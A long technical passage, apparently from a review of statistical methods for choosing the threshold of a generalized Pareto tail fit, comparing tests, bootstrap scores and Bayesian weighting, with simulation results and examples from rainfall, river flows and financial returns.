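| Candidate (quantile) | 80% | 83% | 86% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
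| D_j | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 0.154 |

The last D_j below 0.05 is at the 89% quantile, so ForwardStop picks 92%. Without the correction, taking the first candidate with a p-value above 0.05 gives 86%, and working down from the highest candidate until a test rejects gives 92%. The outcome is fragile, since ForwardStop would also have picked 86% if the p-value at that quantile had been 0.20 instead of 0.12.

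The proof that ForwardStop controls the rate of false rejections requires independent p-values, but p-values from nested samples are not independent. Belzile and Davison therefore call its use here invalid, although the error rates in the simulations by Bader, Yan and Zhang were close to the intended ones. Rounded data cause a more practical problem because the software simulates unrounded samples to get its p-values. When Belzile and Davison rounded their test data, the share of runs that ended at the 80% quantile changed by about 57 percentage points on average. Rounding the simulated samples in the same way would solve this.

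Northrop and Coleman's 2014 test checks the shape parameter ξ instead of the overall fit. Their model lets ξ take a different value between each pair of neighbouring candidates and above the highest one, while keeping the density continuous, so J candidates need J + 1 parameters. The null hypothesis at candidate u_j is that all the shapes from u_j upwards are equal, so that the excesses over u_j follow an ordinary GPD. The full model is hard to fit, but a score test needs only the ordinary GPD fit above u_j. It measures how steeply the likelihood would rise if the shapes could differ.

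Northrop and Coleman plot the p-values and offer two rules: take the lowest candidate threshold that passes the test, or the lowest from which every higher candidate also passes. Murphy and colleagues tried the plot on two simulated samples in which the GPD held exactly above the 17% quantile. In one, the p-value jumped at the 20% quantile, close to the true threshold, but then fell and peaked a second time at the 65% quantile. In the other, the plot gave no indication of the true threshold. The power of the test also depends on the grid of candidates, especially the highest one.

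A deeper limitation of both kinds of test is that the p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the misfit. With 50 excesses, a test can miss a serious misfit, so the rule accepts a threshold that is too low. With a million, the test rejects a GPD whose error at the alarm level is a fraction of a percent. Choosing the candidate with the highest p-value, as Solari and colleagues proposed in 2017, does not help. If the GPD holds above every candidate, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the choice is random.

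### Scores that weigh bias against variance

The expected quantile discrepancy (EQD) of Murphy and colleagues gives each candidate a score that grows both when the curve is wrong and when the data are few. It assumes independent observations from one continuous distribution. For each candidate u with n_u excesses, the steps are:

1. Draw n_u values with replacement from the excesses. This is one bootstrap sample, numbered b.
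2. Fit a GPD to the sample by maximum likelihood, which gives σ_b and ξ_b.
3. Take 500 probabilities, p_j = j/501. For each, compute the quantile of the fitted GPD and the quantile of the bootstrap sample, Q_b(p_j), interpolating between neighbouring values where necessary.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two:

   d_b(u) = (1/500) · Σ | (σ_b/ξ_b)[(1 − p_j)^(−ξ_b) − 1] − Q_b(p_j) |.

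5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for 100 bootstrap samples and average the d_b(u).

The chosen threshold is the candidate with the smallest average.

The score includes bias because a GPD fitted to data from the body of the distribution misses some of the quantiles. It also includes variance, since a sample's quantiles scatter around even the correct curve by an amount roughly proportional to σ/√n_u. On the hand-worked tail, raising u from 10 to 14 keeps 19% of the excesses and increases the scale from 2 to 2.8, so the scatter more than triples. The higher threshold scores better only if it improves the fit by more than this increase.

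Earlier methods measured the fit without allowing for the scatter. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's popular method for power laws picks the threshold that minimizes the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions, and it tends to pick one that is too high. Danielsson and colleagues used the largest gap between quantiles, which nearly always occurs at the few highest values, and their thresholds were also too high.

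Murphy and colleagues tested the effect of resampling by computing the score on the original sample alone. Without resampling, the typical error of the chosen threshold roughly doubled in four of five simulated settings. It fell by a tenth in the fifth, where the distribution turned smoothly into a GPD. Using more than 500 quantiles makes little difference. More bootstrap samples make the choice somewhat steadier, but computing time rises in proportion.

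When EQD fails, it usually chooses too low a threshold, as it did in that fifth setting. The GPD held exactly only above 1, but EQD chose thresholds of about 0.5 on average, because the misfit just below 1 was too small to outweigh the benefit of the extra data. Another weakness is that EQD compares quantiles at equally spaced probabilities, which puts 450 of the 500 comparisons in the lower 90% of the excesses. With u at the 80% quantile, 0.04% of all values exceed the highest quantile compared, so the score does not measure the fit at the alarm level for q = 0.0001.

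In 2025, Collings and colleagues designed TAILS for coastal sea levels to address this weakness. It keeps the bootstrap comparison but gives more weight to high quantiles and drops quantiles below a user-set cutoff. According to Belzile and Davison, it selects much higher thresholds than EQD. This suits forecasts far into the tail, but the cutoff is another setting that the data do not determine, and the score depends on the noisiest quantiles.

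Northrop and colleagues score each candidate by how well it predicts observations that the fit has not used. They add the probability p_u of exceeding u to the GPD's two parameters, and use Bayesian inference, which gives a distribution over plausible parameter values (the posterior) instead of one estimate. All candidates must face the same test, so the highest one also serves as the validation threshold, v. Threshold stability converts a fit at u into one at v, where the probability of an exceedance is

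p_v = p_u(1 + ξ(v − u)/σ_u)^(−1/ξ).

The method then leaves out each observation x_r in turn and predicts it from the others. If x_r is at or below v, its score is the predicted probability of staying there, 1 − p_v. If x_r is above v, its score is p_v times the GPD density of its excess over v. Each is an average over the posterior. The candidate's total is

T(u) = Σ ln f_v(x_r | the other observations, u),

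where f_v is the score just described, and the highest total wins. A threshold that is too low predicts badly because its curve is wrong, and one that is too high predicts badly because its posterior is wide.

Averaging over the posterior matters when ξ is negative, because a single parameter estimate then implies an upper limit. If the omitted observation lies above that limit, its predicted density is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, which would be enough to eliminate the candidate threshold. The posterior includes parameter values with a higher limit, so the averaged density stays positive.

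Applied directly, the method needs a new posterior sample for every omitted observation. Northrop and colleagues instead draw one sample of parameter values θ_j from the posterior for the full data and weight each draw by 1/f_u(x_r | θ_j), where x_r is the omitted observation and f_u is the model's density at threshold u. Dividing by that density removes the influence of x_r. This does not work for the largest observation, because omitting it allows parameter values whose upper limit lies below it, and the full posterior contains none of these to reweight. That case needs a second posterior sample, so each candidate threshold needs two.

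In one simulation, the density was flat up to the 75% quantile and exactly GPD above it. The method chose the 70% quantile most often, which added a little bias but kept more data. It is sensitive to the prior when few excesses remain. For 315 hurricane peaks in the Gulf of Mexico, the 75% threshold gave a median of 56.7 metres for the highest significant wave height in 10,000 years, while the largest ever measured is 20.63 metres. The general-purpose prior behind this forecast put a 41% chance on a GPD shape parameter above 0.5. A prior centred on zero, with a spread based on oceanographers' estimates, cut that chance to 10% and removed the implausible forecasts at the highest thresholds.

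### Averaging over thresholds

The same totals allow a forecaster to avoid choosing at all. With equal prior weight on each candidate, Northrop and colleagues give threshold u_i the weight

w_i = exp(T(u_i)) / Σ exp(T(u_j)).

A candidate whose total is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the other's weight. The forecaster uses these weights to average the predicted probabilities, then solves for the level.

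Averaging the candidates' alarm levels gives a different result from averaging their exceedance probabilities and then finding the level. Two fits from the hand-worked batch can stand in for two candidates, the exponential with σ = 2.5 and the GPD with ξ = 0.2 and σ = 2. For q = 0.000001 their alarm levels are 34.8 and 72.5. With equal weights, averaging the levels gives 53.6, but averaging the probabilities gives about 63, because almost all the chance of exceeding a level that high comes from the heavier tail. Averaging the probabilities therefore gives a level closer to that of the more pessimistic fit, and increasingly so as q gets smaller.

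Averaging over candidate thresholds protects against one bad threshold, but the result depends on which candidates are included. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, the weights were nearly uniform, except for lower weights on the highest thresholds. The result is then close to a plain average, so adding ten low thresholds would shift it towards their bias.

### Models that soften the cut

Real distributions change gradually, so another approach is to let the model bend near the threshold. An extended GPD does this with an extra parameter, κ. If G is the GPD's distribution function, the simplest version sets

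P(excess ≤ y) = G(y)^κ.

When κ = 1 this is the ordinary GPD. Far out, G is close to 1 and 1 − G^κ is close to κ(1 − G), so the tail keeps the shape ξ and only its level changes. Near the threshold, κ makes the density start low or high. The alarm level becomes

z_q = u + (σ/ξ)[(1 − (1 − qn/N_u)^(1/κ))^(−ξ) − 1].

A forecaster can use the model directly with a low u, or use it to find a threshold by raising u until the confidence interval for κ includes 1. However, κ trades off against σ and ξ, much as those two do against each other, so the uncertainty of all three grows considerably, while that of the alarm level grows less. Wide intervals for κ easily include 1, which makes the selection rule lenient. This version also forces the density at the threshold to be zero when κ is above 1 and infinite when κ is below 1. Gamet and Jalbert's 2022 version, built on the beta distribution, avoids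 this. Belzile and Davison fitted several extended models to the rainfall data and got nearly the same 100-year level from all of them, though the upper limits tended to be higher.

A spliced model describes all the data, with a distribution H for the body and a GPD for the tail. If φ is the probability of exceeding u, its distribution function is

F(x) = (1 − φ)H(x)/H(u) for x ≤ u, and F(x) = 1 − φ + φG(x − u) for x > u.

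The likelihood can now estimate u, along with its uncertainty, like any other parameter. But most of the data lie in the body, so if H is a poor choice, the estimate of u may shift to compensate for the misfit there. On the rainfall data, the estimate of u was the 85.5% quantile with a Weibull body and the 80% quantile with a gamma body, and the shape estimates were 0.08 and 0.16 respectively. Neither distribution fitted the body adequately. The likelihood for u also tends to have several peaks. Requiring the body and tail to join smoothly makes each fit depend on the other, so a misfit in either can distort the tail quantiles. Murphy and colleagues excluded models that fit the body and tail together from their comparison because the results depend on the data below the threshold.

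Bias-reduced estimators keep a low threshold and subtract the bias. They apply to heavy tails and start from the gaps between neighbouring logarithms, Z_j = j(ln X_j − ln X_(j+1)), where X_1 is the largest value, X_2 the next, and so on. For a pure power law, the Z_j are exponential with mean ξ, and their average over the top k is Hill's estimator. When the tail deviates from a power law, the mean of Z_j is approximately

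ξ + b(j/(k + 1))^(−ρ),

where ρ is negative. The deviation disappears as j approaches zero, so fitting this curve and reading off its value at zero gives a corrected ξ. With ρ fixed at −1 the curve is a straight line. Its intercept is the corrected estimate, with the fourfold variance mentioned earlier. Estimating ρ as well costs more, and Belzile and Davison found that methods with a fixed ρ were generally more robust, even when the fixed value was wrong.

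### Streams and thousands of series

A person has to read each plot, so the graphical procedures do not scale. The work in the other procedures depends mainly on how many times they fit a tail. The table shows the work for one series and 40 candidate thresholds.

| Procedure | Work for one series |
|---|---|
| Mean excess or Hill estimates | No GPD fits, only sorting and running sums |
| Shape estimates, score tests, Anderson–Darling tests with tabulated p-values | 40 GPD fits |
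| Extended GPD at every candidate | 40 fits with an extra parameter |
| EQD, or TAILS with the same number of bootstrap samples | 4,000 GPD fits |
| Bayesian leave-one-out | 80 posterior samples of 1,000 to 10,000 draws each |

At the 18 milliseconds per fit implied by SPOT's timing, 40 fits take 0.7 seconds and 4,000 take 72 seconds. Over 10,000 series on one processor, the procedures that use 40 fits take about two hours, and EQD, which uses 4,000, takes more than eight days. Running the series in parallel on 100 processors would bring EQD down to about two hours. A faster fitting routine or a grid of ten candidates would also save time.

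The fast tests are fast only when their tables apply. The tables don't apply to rounded data, so the forecaster has to simulate and refit rounded samples. With 1,000 samples per candidate, this takes 40,000 fits, ten times as many as EQD. Methods without GPD fits can also be slow. A double bootstrap that chooses k for Hill's estimator took over two minutes with 1,000 exceedances.

EQD does not need to be rerun after each new value of a stream, because the best threshold changes slowly with sample size. A monitor could select the threshold again each time the stream doubles in length, which happens about ten times between 1,000 values and a million. It can raise its threshold later but cannot lower it without the values it has discarded, so it would store the excesses over the lowest candidate, perhaps the 90% quantile, and use only those above the current threshold to compute the alarm level.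 Storing more excesses takes more memory but does not slow the check on each ordinary value.

The list would also have to include the values that raised alarms, at least for choosing the threshold, because leaving them out shortens the tail that every score and test examines. Real attacks and faults could then distort the choice, so someone would need to remove the values confirmed to come from them.

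Over thousands of series, some runs will fail. When Bader applied the tests to rainfall extremes at 720 sites in the coastal western United States, the tests rejected every candidate threshold at some sites. A pipeline therefore needs a fallback, such as the shrinking fraction of the data that Belzile and Davison recommend. EQD always returns a threshold, but if it picks the lowest candidate, the grid may simply start too high. Belzile and Davison add that related series, such as neighbouring rain gauges, should have similar thresholds. Smoothing the thresholds across related series could reduce noise in the choices, though most procedures treat each series on its own.

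## How well the selection procedures perform, and the uncertainty they leave

Measuring a selection procedure's error requires knowing the true tail, so most tests use simulated data. For their 2026 review, Belzile and Davison drew samples of 2,000 independent values from 16 distributions, including the gamma, lognormal, Fréchet and Student-t. They applied 18 likelihood-based methods to 19 candidate thresholds, from the 80% to the 98% quantile, to estimate the 0.999 quantile, which about two values in each sample exceed.

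The benchmark was an oracle that uses the true quantile to pick the candidate threshold with the closest estimate. The thresholds it picked were mostly between the 87% and 90% quantiles. The table gives the median ratio of each method's error to the oracle's, for some of the methods and distributions. In the last column, the data follow a GPD whose shape parameter jumps from −0.5 to 0.25 at the 90% quantile.

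| Method | Exponential | Gamma | Lognormal | Fréchet | Loggamma | Jump in shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable shape estimates | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Straight mean excess line | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Northrop and Coleman's score test | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Wadsworth's method | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| EQD | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
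| TAILS | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Averaging over thresholds | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

No method was best for every distribution, and none can match the oracle's error, which would be a ratio of 1. For exponential data, the GPD holds exactly above every candidate threshold, so no threshold is wrong, yet every method's error was at least 1.6 times the oracle's. The 19 fits to these data differ only through sampling noise, and the oracle picks the one that happened to have the smallest error. Chance may also explain the range of thresholds the oracle chose most often, since the middle of the grid is the 89% quantile.

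The mean excess rule did surprisingly well because low thresholds are hard to beat at this sample size. With 2,000 values, the 80% quantile leaves 400 excesses and the 98% quantile only 40, while the bias from starting at 80% is small for a quantile as moderate as 0.999. Belzile and Davison call the rule's weighting scheme "wholly inadequate" because it chose lower thresholds as the samples grew, when it should have chosen higher ones. Most methods returned the 80% quantile, the lowest available, more often than any other. A forecaster with 2,000 values and a moderate risk level would therefore lose little by skipping threshold selection and fitting the top 20%.

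Most of the methods also changed their choices by only 1% or 2% between sample sizes of 1,000 and 4,000 values. Over the same range, the formula's best fraction for the Burr distribution and Hill's estimator drops from 12.6% to 7.9%.

The table's ratios for Wadsworth's method leave out the 33% of runs in which it returned no threshold even after Belzile and Davison thinned the grid and added small random noise to the data.

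A second simulation compared 21 methods that search for a threshold among the observations themselves instead of on a short grid. Most of them are built on Hill's estimator. Many selected very different thresholds when Belzile and Davison let them search the whole sample instead of its upper half. One method gave no valid answer in about 80% of runs, and another typically estimated the 0.999 quantile at about three times its true value. Hill's estimator did best on very heavy tails and worst on light ones.

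### Padova's summer rainfall

With real data the true level is unknown, but the estimates from different methods can be compared. Belzile and Davison used 3,311 daily rainfall totals above 2 millimetres from the summers of 1878 to 2016 at Padova. The likelihood-based methods gave thresholds from 13.6 millimetres, with 663 exceedances, to 53.1 millimetres, with 34, but their 100-year levels all lay between 108 and 125 millimetres. The Hill-type methods gave levels from 48 to 348 millimetres.

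The two families diverge most when they keep many observations. The table pairs fits with similar numbers of exceedances.

| Exceedances (GPD, Hill) | GPD shape | GPD 100-year level (mm) | Hill shape | Hill 100-year level (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 41 | 0.09 | 117 | 0.31 | 140 |
| 100, 107 | 0.24 | 125 | 0.30 | 136 |
| 332, 297 | 0.12 | 115 | 0.37 | 180 |
| 544, 548 | 0.08 | 110 | 0.51 | 348 |

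The GPD levels stay close together because shape and scale compensate for each other, as described earlier. Hill's estimator fixes the scale at ξu, so the scale can't adjust separately from the shape. In the last row, where u is 16 millimetres, the GPD fit has a scale of about 12 millimetres, but with its shape of 0.08, ξu is only 1.3 millimetres. Many days above the threshold brought twice as much rain as the threshold, and a pure power law can match that only with a large shape. Weissman's formula then multiplies the threshold by about 390^0.51, or roughly 21, to reach the 100-year level.

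The rainfall record rules out both ends of the Hill-type range of 100-year levels, 48 and 348 millimetres. Rainfall exceeded 48 millimetres on 45 days in 139 summers, about once every three years, so 48 millimetres cannot be a 100-year level. That figure came from a method that combines Weissman's formula with a different estimate of the shape. The upper end, 348 millimetres, is more than twice the largest total, which must have been about 157 millimetres. That total can be worked out from the second-largest, 117.6 millimetres, and a Hill estimate of 0.29 from a method that kept a single exceedance. With one exceedance, Hill's estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest value to the second-largest.

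The GPD fits agree partly because the target is the 100-year level, and 139 summers of data already contain about one 100-year event. At 10,000 years, two of the fits differ widely, giving about 220 millimetres with a threshold of 13.6 millimetres and about 400 with a threshold of 37.9. Even at 100 years, the uncertainty of a single fit is as large as the spread between the methods. The covariance formula given earlier gives a standard error for the 100-year level of about 10 millimetres with the lower threshold and 21 with the higher one.

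Belzile and Davison report thresholds at opposite ends of the grid for Northrop and Coleman's score test. In discussing the p-value plot, they take the test to select the 80% quantile, but their table of results lists the 99% quantile, probably because their automated version works downwards from the highest candidate.

### Tests with a known threshold

Murphy and colleagues tested EQD on data with a true threshold. In Cases 1 to 3, one value in six is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and the rest follow a GPD above 1, with shape 0.1 in Cases 1 and 2 and −0.05 in Case 3. Case 4 is harder because its density is smooth and becomes exactly GPD only above the 72% quantile. They also tested EQD on Gaussian data, for which no threshold is exactly right.

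Each case had 500 samples, and the candidate thresholds in Cases 1 to 4 ran from the 0% to the 95% quantile. The table shows the root-mean-square error in estimating the level that a value exceeds with probability 1/(100n), which lies well beyond the data.

| Data | n | True level | EQD | Wadsworth | Northrop and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1,200 | 11.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Case 2 | 480 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 22.9 |
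| Case 3 | 2,400 | 5.6 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Case 4 | 1,000 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Gaussian | 2,000 | 4.4 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian | 20,000 | 4.9 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

EQD had the smallest error in all four cases, and also at the less extreme levels 1/n and 1/(10n). The figures for Wadsworth's method again leave out failed runs, which made up 26% of the samples in Case 2. The method's large-sample formulas helped only with 20,000 values from the Case 1 distribution, where it was slightly better than EQD.

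Errors in the threshold had a fairly small effect on errors in the level. In Case 1, the typical threshold error was 0.048 for EQD and 0.349 for Wadsworth's method, about seven times as large, but the resulting errors in the level differed by only 11%.

The typical error also does not show whether a method tends to estimate too high or too low. In Case 4, EQD's levels were too low by 1.4 on average, compared with 0.3 for the method of Northrop and colleagues, whose estimates varied much more. A dike builder may prefer the larger scatter to the larger bias. Northrop and colleagues similarly note that a definitive ranking in their own simulations depends on how serious overestimates are relative to underestimates.

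EQD's median threshold was the 75% quantile for Gaussian samples of 2,000 values and the 87.5% quantile for samples of 20,000. These thresholds are low for a distribution that approaches its limit so slowly, and they explain why the error hardly fell with ten times as much data. The scatter shrank, but the average bias stayed at about −0.5.

### Why the two rankings differ

Belzile and Davison's 2026 review ranks the same methods differently. They count EQD among the good performers, but TAILS, threshold averaging and (when it worked) Wadsworth's method each matched or beat it on 15 of the review's 16 distributions. The differences were largest for heavy tails.

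EQD does well in Cases 1 to 3 mainly because the density just above the threshold is five times the density just below it. EQD tends to choose low thresholds, and this jump stops it at the right place. Murphy and colleagues give much the same explanation for its small bias in these cases. Belzile and Davison avoided distributions with such jumps because real data seldom have them. The density in Case 4 is smooth, with no jump to stop EQD, so it chose too low a threshold.

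The candidate thresholds differ too. With a grid that starts at the 0% quantile, a method can choose a threshold that is much too low or much too high. In Case 1, the right threshold leaves 1,000 excesses and the highest candidate leaves 60. The review's grid starts at the 80% quantile, so it includes no thresholds deep in the body of the data, and a wrong choice matters less.

The two studies also measure error differently. A few extreme estimates can dominate a root-mean-square error but barely affect a median ratio. The error of 22.9 in Case 2 is more than twice the level being estimated, and probably reflects a few samples with very high thresholds and very heavy fitted tails. Murphy and colleagues also tested the version of the Northrop method that picks a single threshold. The version that did well in the review averages over thresholds, which makes it less prone to such extreme estimates.

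EQD does well in Case 4, which has no sharp break, so its good results are not just a product of the test data. But one smooth case is weak evidence that it beats the other procedures in general.

### The River Nidd

The flow of the River Nidd in Yorkshire is a standard difficult example for threshold selection. The data are 154 storm peaks above 65 cubic metres per second between 1934 and 1969. Low thresholds give an estimated shape parameter of about 0.5 (a very heavy tail), and high thresholds give about −0.5 (a firm upper limit). Murphy and colleagues ran three selection methods with seven sets of candidate thresholds. The table gives each chosen threshold as a quantile of the 154 peaks.

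| Candidate quantiles | EQD | Wadsworth | Northrop and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1% from 0% to 93% | 3% | none | 6% |
| Every 1% from 0% to 90% | 3% | none | 0% |
| Every 1% from 0% to 80% | 3% | none | 75% |
| 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 0% | none | 80% |
| 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 0%, 10%, 40%, 70% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The choice of grid affects the estimated shape as well as the threshold. EQD's threshold at the 3% quantile gives a shape of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.46. Wadsworth's threshold at the 90% quantile leaves about 15 peaks and gives a shape of −0.15, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.70, which is consistent with almost any kind of tail.

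EQD looks very stable in this table, but in Belzile and Davison's review it kept only 30 peaks, from candidate thresholds that kept between 20 and about 150. The choice of grid alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the percentile grids also included thresholds that leave about 30 peaks. The cause may be EQD's random resampling or a difference in software. Most of the other likelihood-based methods kept either about 20 peaks or nearly all of them.

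The review's other data sets show a similar spread. For 2,167 Danish fire losses, the likelihood-based methods kept between 22 and 434 exceedances and the Hill-type methods between 17 and 1,796.

### No correct threshold

Better methods would not remove the cause of these disagreements. Belzile and Davison argue that in most data the body of the distribution turns into the tail gradually, so there is no "correct threshold" and a procedure can only find a good compromise.

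Northrop and colleagues found the same in simulations of 500 values each. For Gaussian data, the average weights on the candidate thresholds were nearly equal, with a slight peak between the 70% and 80% quantiles. The 50% quantile nevertheless ranked best slightly more often than any other. Averaging over the candidates gave more bias than always using the 90% quantile but much less scatter.

In their simulation with an exact GPD tail above the 75% quantile, averaging in fits at lower thresholds lowered the estimates but made them less variable than the fit at 75%. Neither approach was clearly better. Reporting only one threshold and one fitted tail leaves out a source of uncertainty, because another sample, grid or method could easily have led to a different threshold.

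### The double bootstrap

The usual confidence interval treats the threshold as known. One way to compute it is to simulate many sets of excesses from the fitted GPD, refit each one, and see how much the level varies. The double bootstrap of Murphy and colleagues repeats the choice of threshold as well:

1. Draw n values with replacement from the whole data set, including the values below the threshold.
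2. Run the selection procedure on this resample and fit a GPD above the threshold it returns.
3. Simulate 200 sets of excesses from that GPD, each with as many excesses as the resample had.
4. Refit the GPD to each set and compute the level of interest.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for 200 resamples, which gives 40,000 levels.

The interval is the middle 95% of these levels. Because step 1 resamples the data, the method needs no model for the body of the distribution.

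Step 2 takes most of the computing time. With EQD and 20 candidates, each resample needs 2,000 fits for the threshold and 200 for the simulated sets, for a total of 440,000. At SPOT's 18 milliseconds per fit, that takes about 2.2 hours on one processor. This is acceptable for a dike or an annual review of alarm levels, but too slow for refitting after every new peak.

Murphy and colleagues checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true level in 500 samples, using EQD to choose the threshold.

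| Data | Chance of exceeding the level | Coverage, threshold treated as known | Coverage, double bootstrap | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 4, n = 1,000 | 1/n | 83% | 95% | 1.48 |
| | 1/(10n) | 80% | 95% | 1.55 |
| | 1/(100n) | 79% | 94% | 1.62 |
| Gaussian, n = 2,000 | 1/n | 75% | 87% | 1.50 |
| | 1/(10n) | 62% | 81% | 1.58 |
| | 1/(100n) | 51% | 76% | 1.67 |

In Case 4, intervals that ignored the choice of threshold missed the true value about four times as often as they should have. Also allowing for uncertainty in the chance of exceeding the threshold, without choosing the threshold again, made almost no difference. The double bootstrap brought coverage to the intended level, but its intervals were 48% to 62% wider. For the River Nidd, the double bootstrap widened the interval by 38% for the 100-year flow and 52% for the 1,000-year flow.

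The algorithm suggests that the improvement could come from counting the sampling variance twice, whereas Murphy and colleagues credit it to including the uncertainty about the threshold. If step 2 always returned the same threshold, the fits to the 200 resamples would still scatter, with some variance V, because the resamples differ. Simulating from each fit and refitting would add roughly V again. The total of about 2V would make the interval about √2, or 1.41, times as wide as one based on V alone.

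The published figures are consistent with this. For nominal 50% intervals in Case 4, the average ratio of widths was 1.41 at all nine levels tested. The thresholds selected by EQD varied little in that case, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so threshold variation could not have added much width. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from counting the sampling error twice.

The intervals that treated the threshold as known probably fell short of 95% coverage because of bias. At probability 1/(100n) in Case 4, EQD's estimated levels were too low by about half their standard deviation. Simulating from the fitted GPD cannot reveal this bias, because the fit is already too low. If bias was the cause, the double bootstrap reached 95% partly because its extra width happened to offset it.

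Running the resampling procedure with the threshold held fixed would show how much the selection step contributes. A version that needs less computation would also show this, by choosing a threshold for each resample, fitting the GPD once and using the resulting 200 levels directly.

This would also explain the Gaussian results, where the bias at probability 1/(100n) was −0.52, larger in magnitude than the standard deviation of 0.47, and the wider intervals did not make up for it. Murphy and colleagues suggest that with realistic sample sizes no threshold is high enough to overcome the bias for Gaussian data. Coverage was lower still at probability 1/(500n), where the nominal 95% interval contained the true level in 72% of samples with the double bootstrap and 47% without it.

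## Thresholds that vary with time or with predictors

The selection procedures above choose a single threshold u and assume that all the data come from one distribution. Data from rivers, markets and networks violate this assumption because they have seasons, trends and volatile periods. DSPOT's moving average adjusts for a drifting level, but if the spread of the data also changes, a constant threshold is exceeded mainly during volatile periods, and many of those exceedances are not extreme for their time.

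### One threshold for two seasons

Suppose a year has a calm and a stormy season of equal length. Values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 in the calm season and mean 2 in the stormy season. Then 5% of all values exceed the level u = 4.78.

| | Calm season | Stormy season |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing u = 4.78 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Exceedances in 500 values | 4 | 46 |
| The season's own 95% quantile | 3.0 | 6.0 |
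| Level passed once in 10,000 values | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| Chance of passing a year-round alarm level of 17.0 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 5,000 |

Nearly all the exceedances come from the stormy season, where about one value in eleven is above u. Excesses in real data approach a GPD only high in the tail, so the same u can be too low for one season and needlessly high for the other.

The constant threshold barely reduces the accuracy of the marginal forecast. An exponential fit to the excesses puts the 1-in-10,000 level at 16.7, close to the true level of 17.0. But the conditional forecast fails. In the calm season, a reading of 12 or higher has a probability of six in a million, yet it raises no alarm.

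Giving each season its own 95% quantile as a threshold is not enough if the fit still pools the excesses. The pooled mean excess is 1.5, which gives alarm levels of 12.3 for the calm season and 15.3 for the stormy one. Stormy-season values then exceed their level almost five times as often as intended, and calm-season values about 1/22 as often as intended. The scale σ has to vary with the threshold. Pooling also distorts the shape ξ, which is 0 in both seasons, but matching the mean and variance of the mixed excesses gives ξ = 0.09.

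The simplest remedy is to analyse only one season. Van Dantzig's colleagues did this with winter storm tides, and Belzile and Davison kept only the July to September rainfall at Padova to reduce seasonality. This requires periods with known dates, so it doesn't suit financial turbulence, which doesn't follow the calendar.

### Filtering first, then fitting

McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, divide out the changing volatility before they fit the tail. (The journal version appeared in 2000.) They write the loss on day t as

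X_t = μ_t + s_t Z_t,

where μ_t is the expected loss, s_t is the day's volatility and the Z_t are independent shocks with mean 0 and variance 1. Yesterday's loss determines the expected loss, μ_t = φX_{t−1}. The volatility follows a GARCH model, a standard description of markets in which large moves follow large moves:

s_t² = α_0 + α_1(X_{t−1} − μ_{t−1})² + βs_{t−1}².

The forecast then takes four steps:

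1. Estimate φ, α_0, α_1 and β from the last 1,000 days by maximum likelihood, as if the shocks were Gaussian. The estimates remain reasonable when they are not.
2. Compute the standardised residuals, (X_t − μ_t)/s_t.
3. Fit a GPD to the 100 largest residuals, with the 101st as the threshold, and compute the alarm level z_q for the residuals.
4. Scale back. Tomorrow's alarm level is μ_{t+1} + s_{t+1}z_q.

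On one 1,000-day stretch of the S&P index, the residuals gave a threshold of 1.215, ξ = 0.224 and σ = 0.568. For q = 0.01, z_q = 1.215 + (0.568/0.224)(0.1^(−0.224) − 1) ≈ 2.93, compared with 2.33 for Gaussian shocks. With an expected loss of zero, the alarm level is a loss of 2.9% when the forecast volatility is 1% and 8.8% when it is 3%. In the original units, the threshold is μ_t + 1.215s_t and the GPD scale is 0.568s_t, so the threshold and scale move together, as they needed to for the two seasons, while ξ stays fixed.

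The forecaster must still choose how many residuals to include in the tail. McNeil and Frey simulated 1,000 samples of 1,000 values from a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The GPD estimate of the 99% quantile was most accurate with about 100 exceedances and changed little with any number above about 50. Hill's estimator quickly became less accurate beyond about 70 exceedances.

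They then tested the method on five daily price series, refitting everything each day to the previous 1,000 days of data. The table gives the number of days on which the loss exceeded the forecast 99.5% quantile.

| Series | Expected | Filter, then GPD | Filter with Gaussian shocks | GPD on raw returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P index | 37 | 43 | 63 | 50 |
| DAX index | 26 | 24 | 44 | 36 |
| BMW shares | 26 | 29 | 57 | 31 |
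| Dollar–pound rate | 16 | 21 | 41 | 21 |
| Gold | 17 | 18 | 33 | 11 |

Over the five series and three levels (95%, 99% and 99.5%), a binomial test never rejected the filtered GPD, but it rejected the Gaussian version 11 times out of 15 and the GPD on raw returns three times. The raw-return method produced roughly the right number of violations, but at the wrong times, several in a row during periods of stress. The binomial test counts violations but ignores their timing, so it understates the advantage of filtering.

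The comparison also stops at one day in 200. A 1,000-day window has about five days beyond that level, so the results provide little information about q = 0.0001.

### Letting a regression set the threshold

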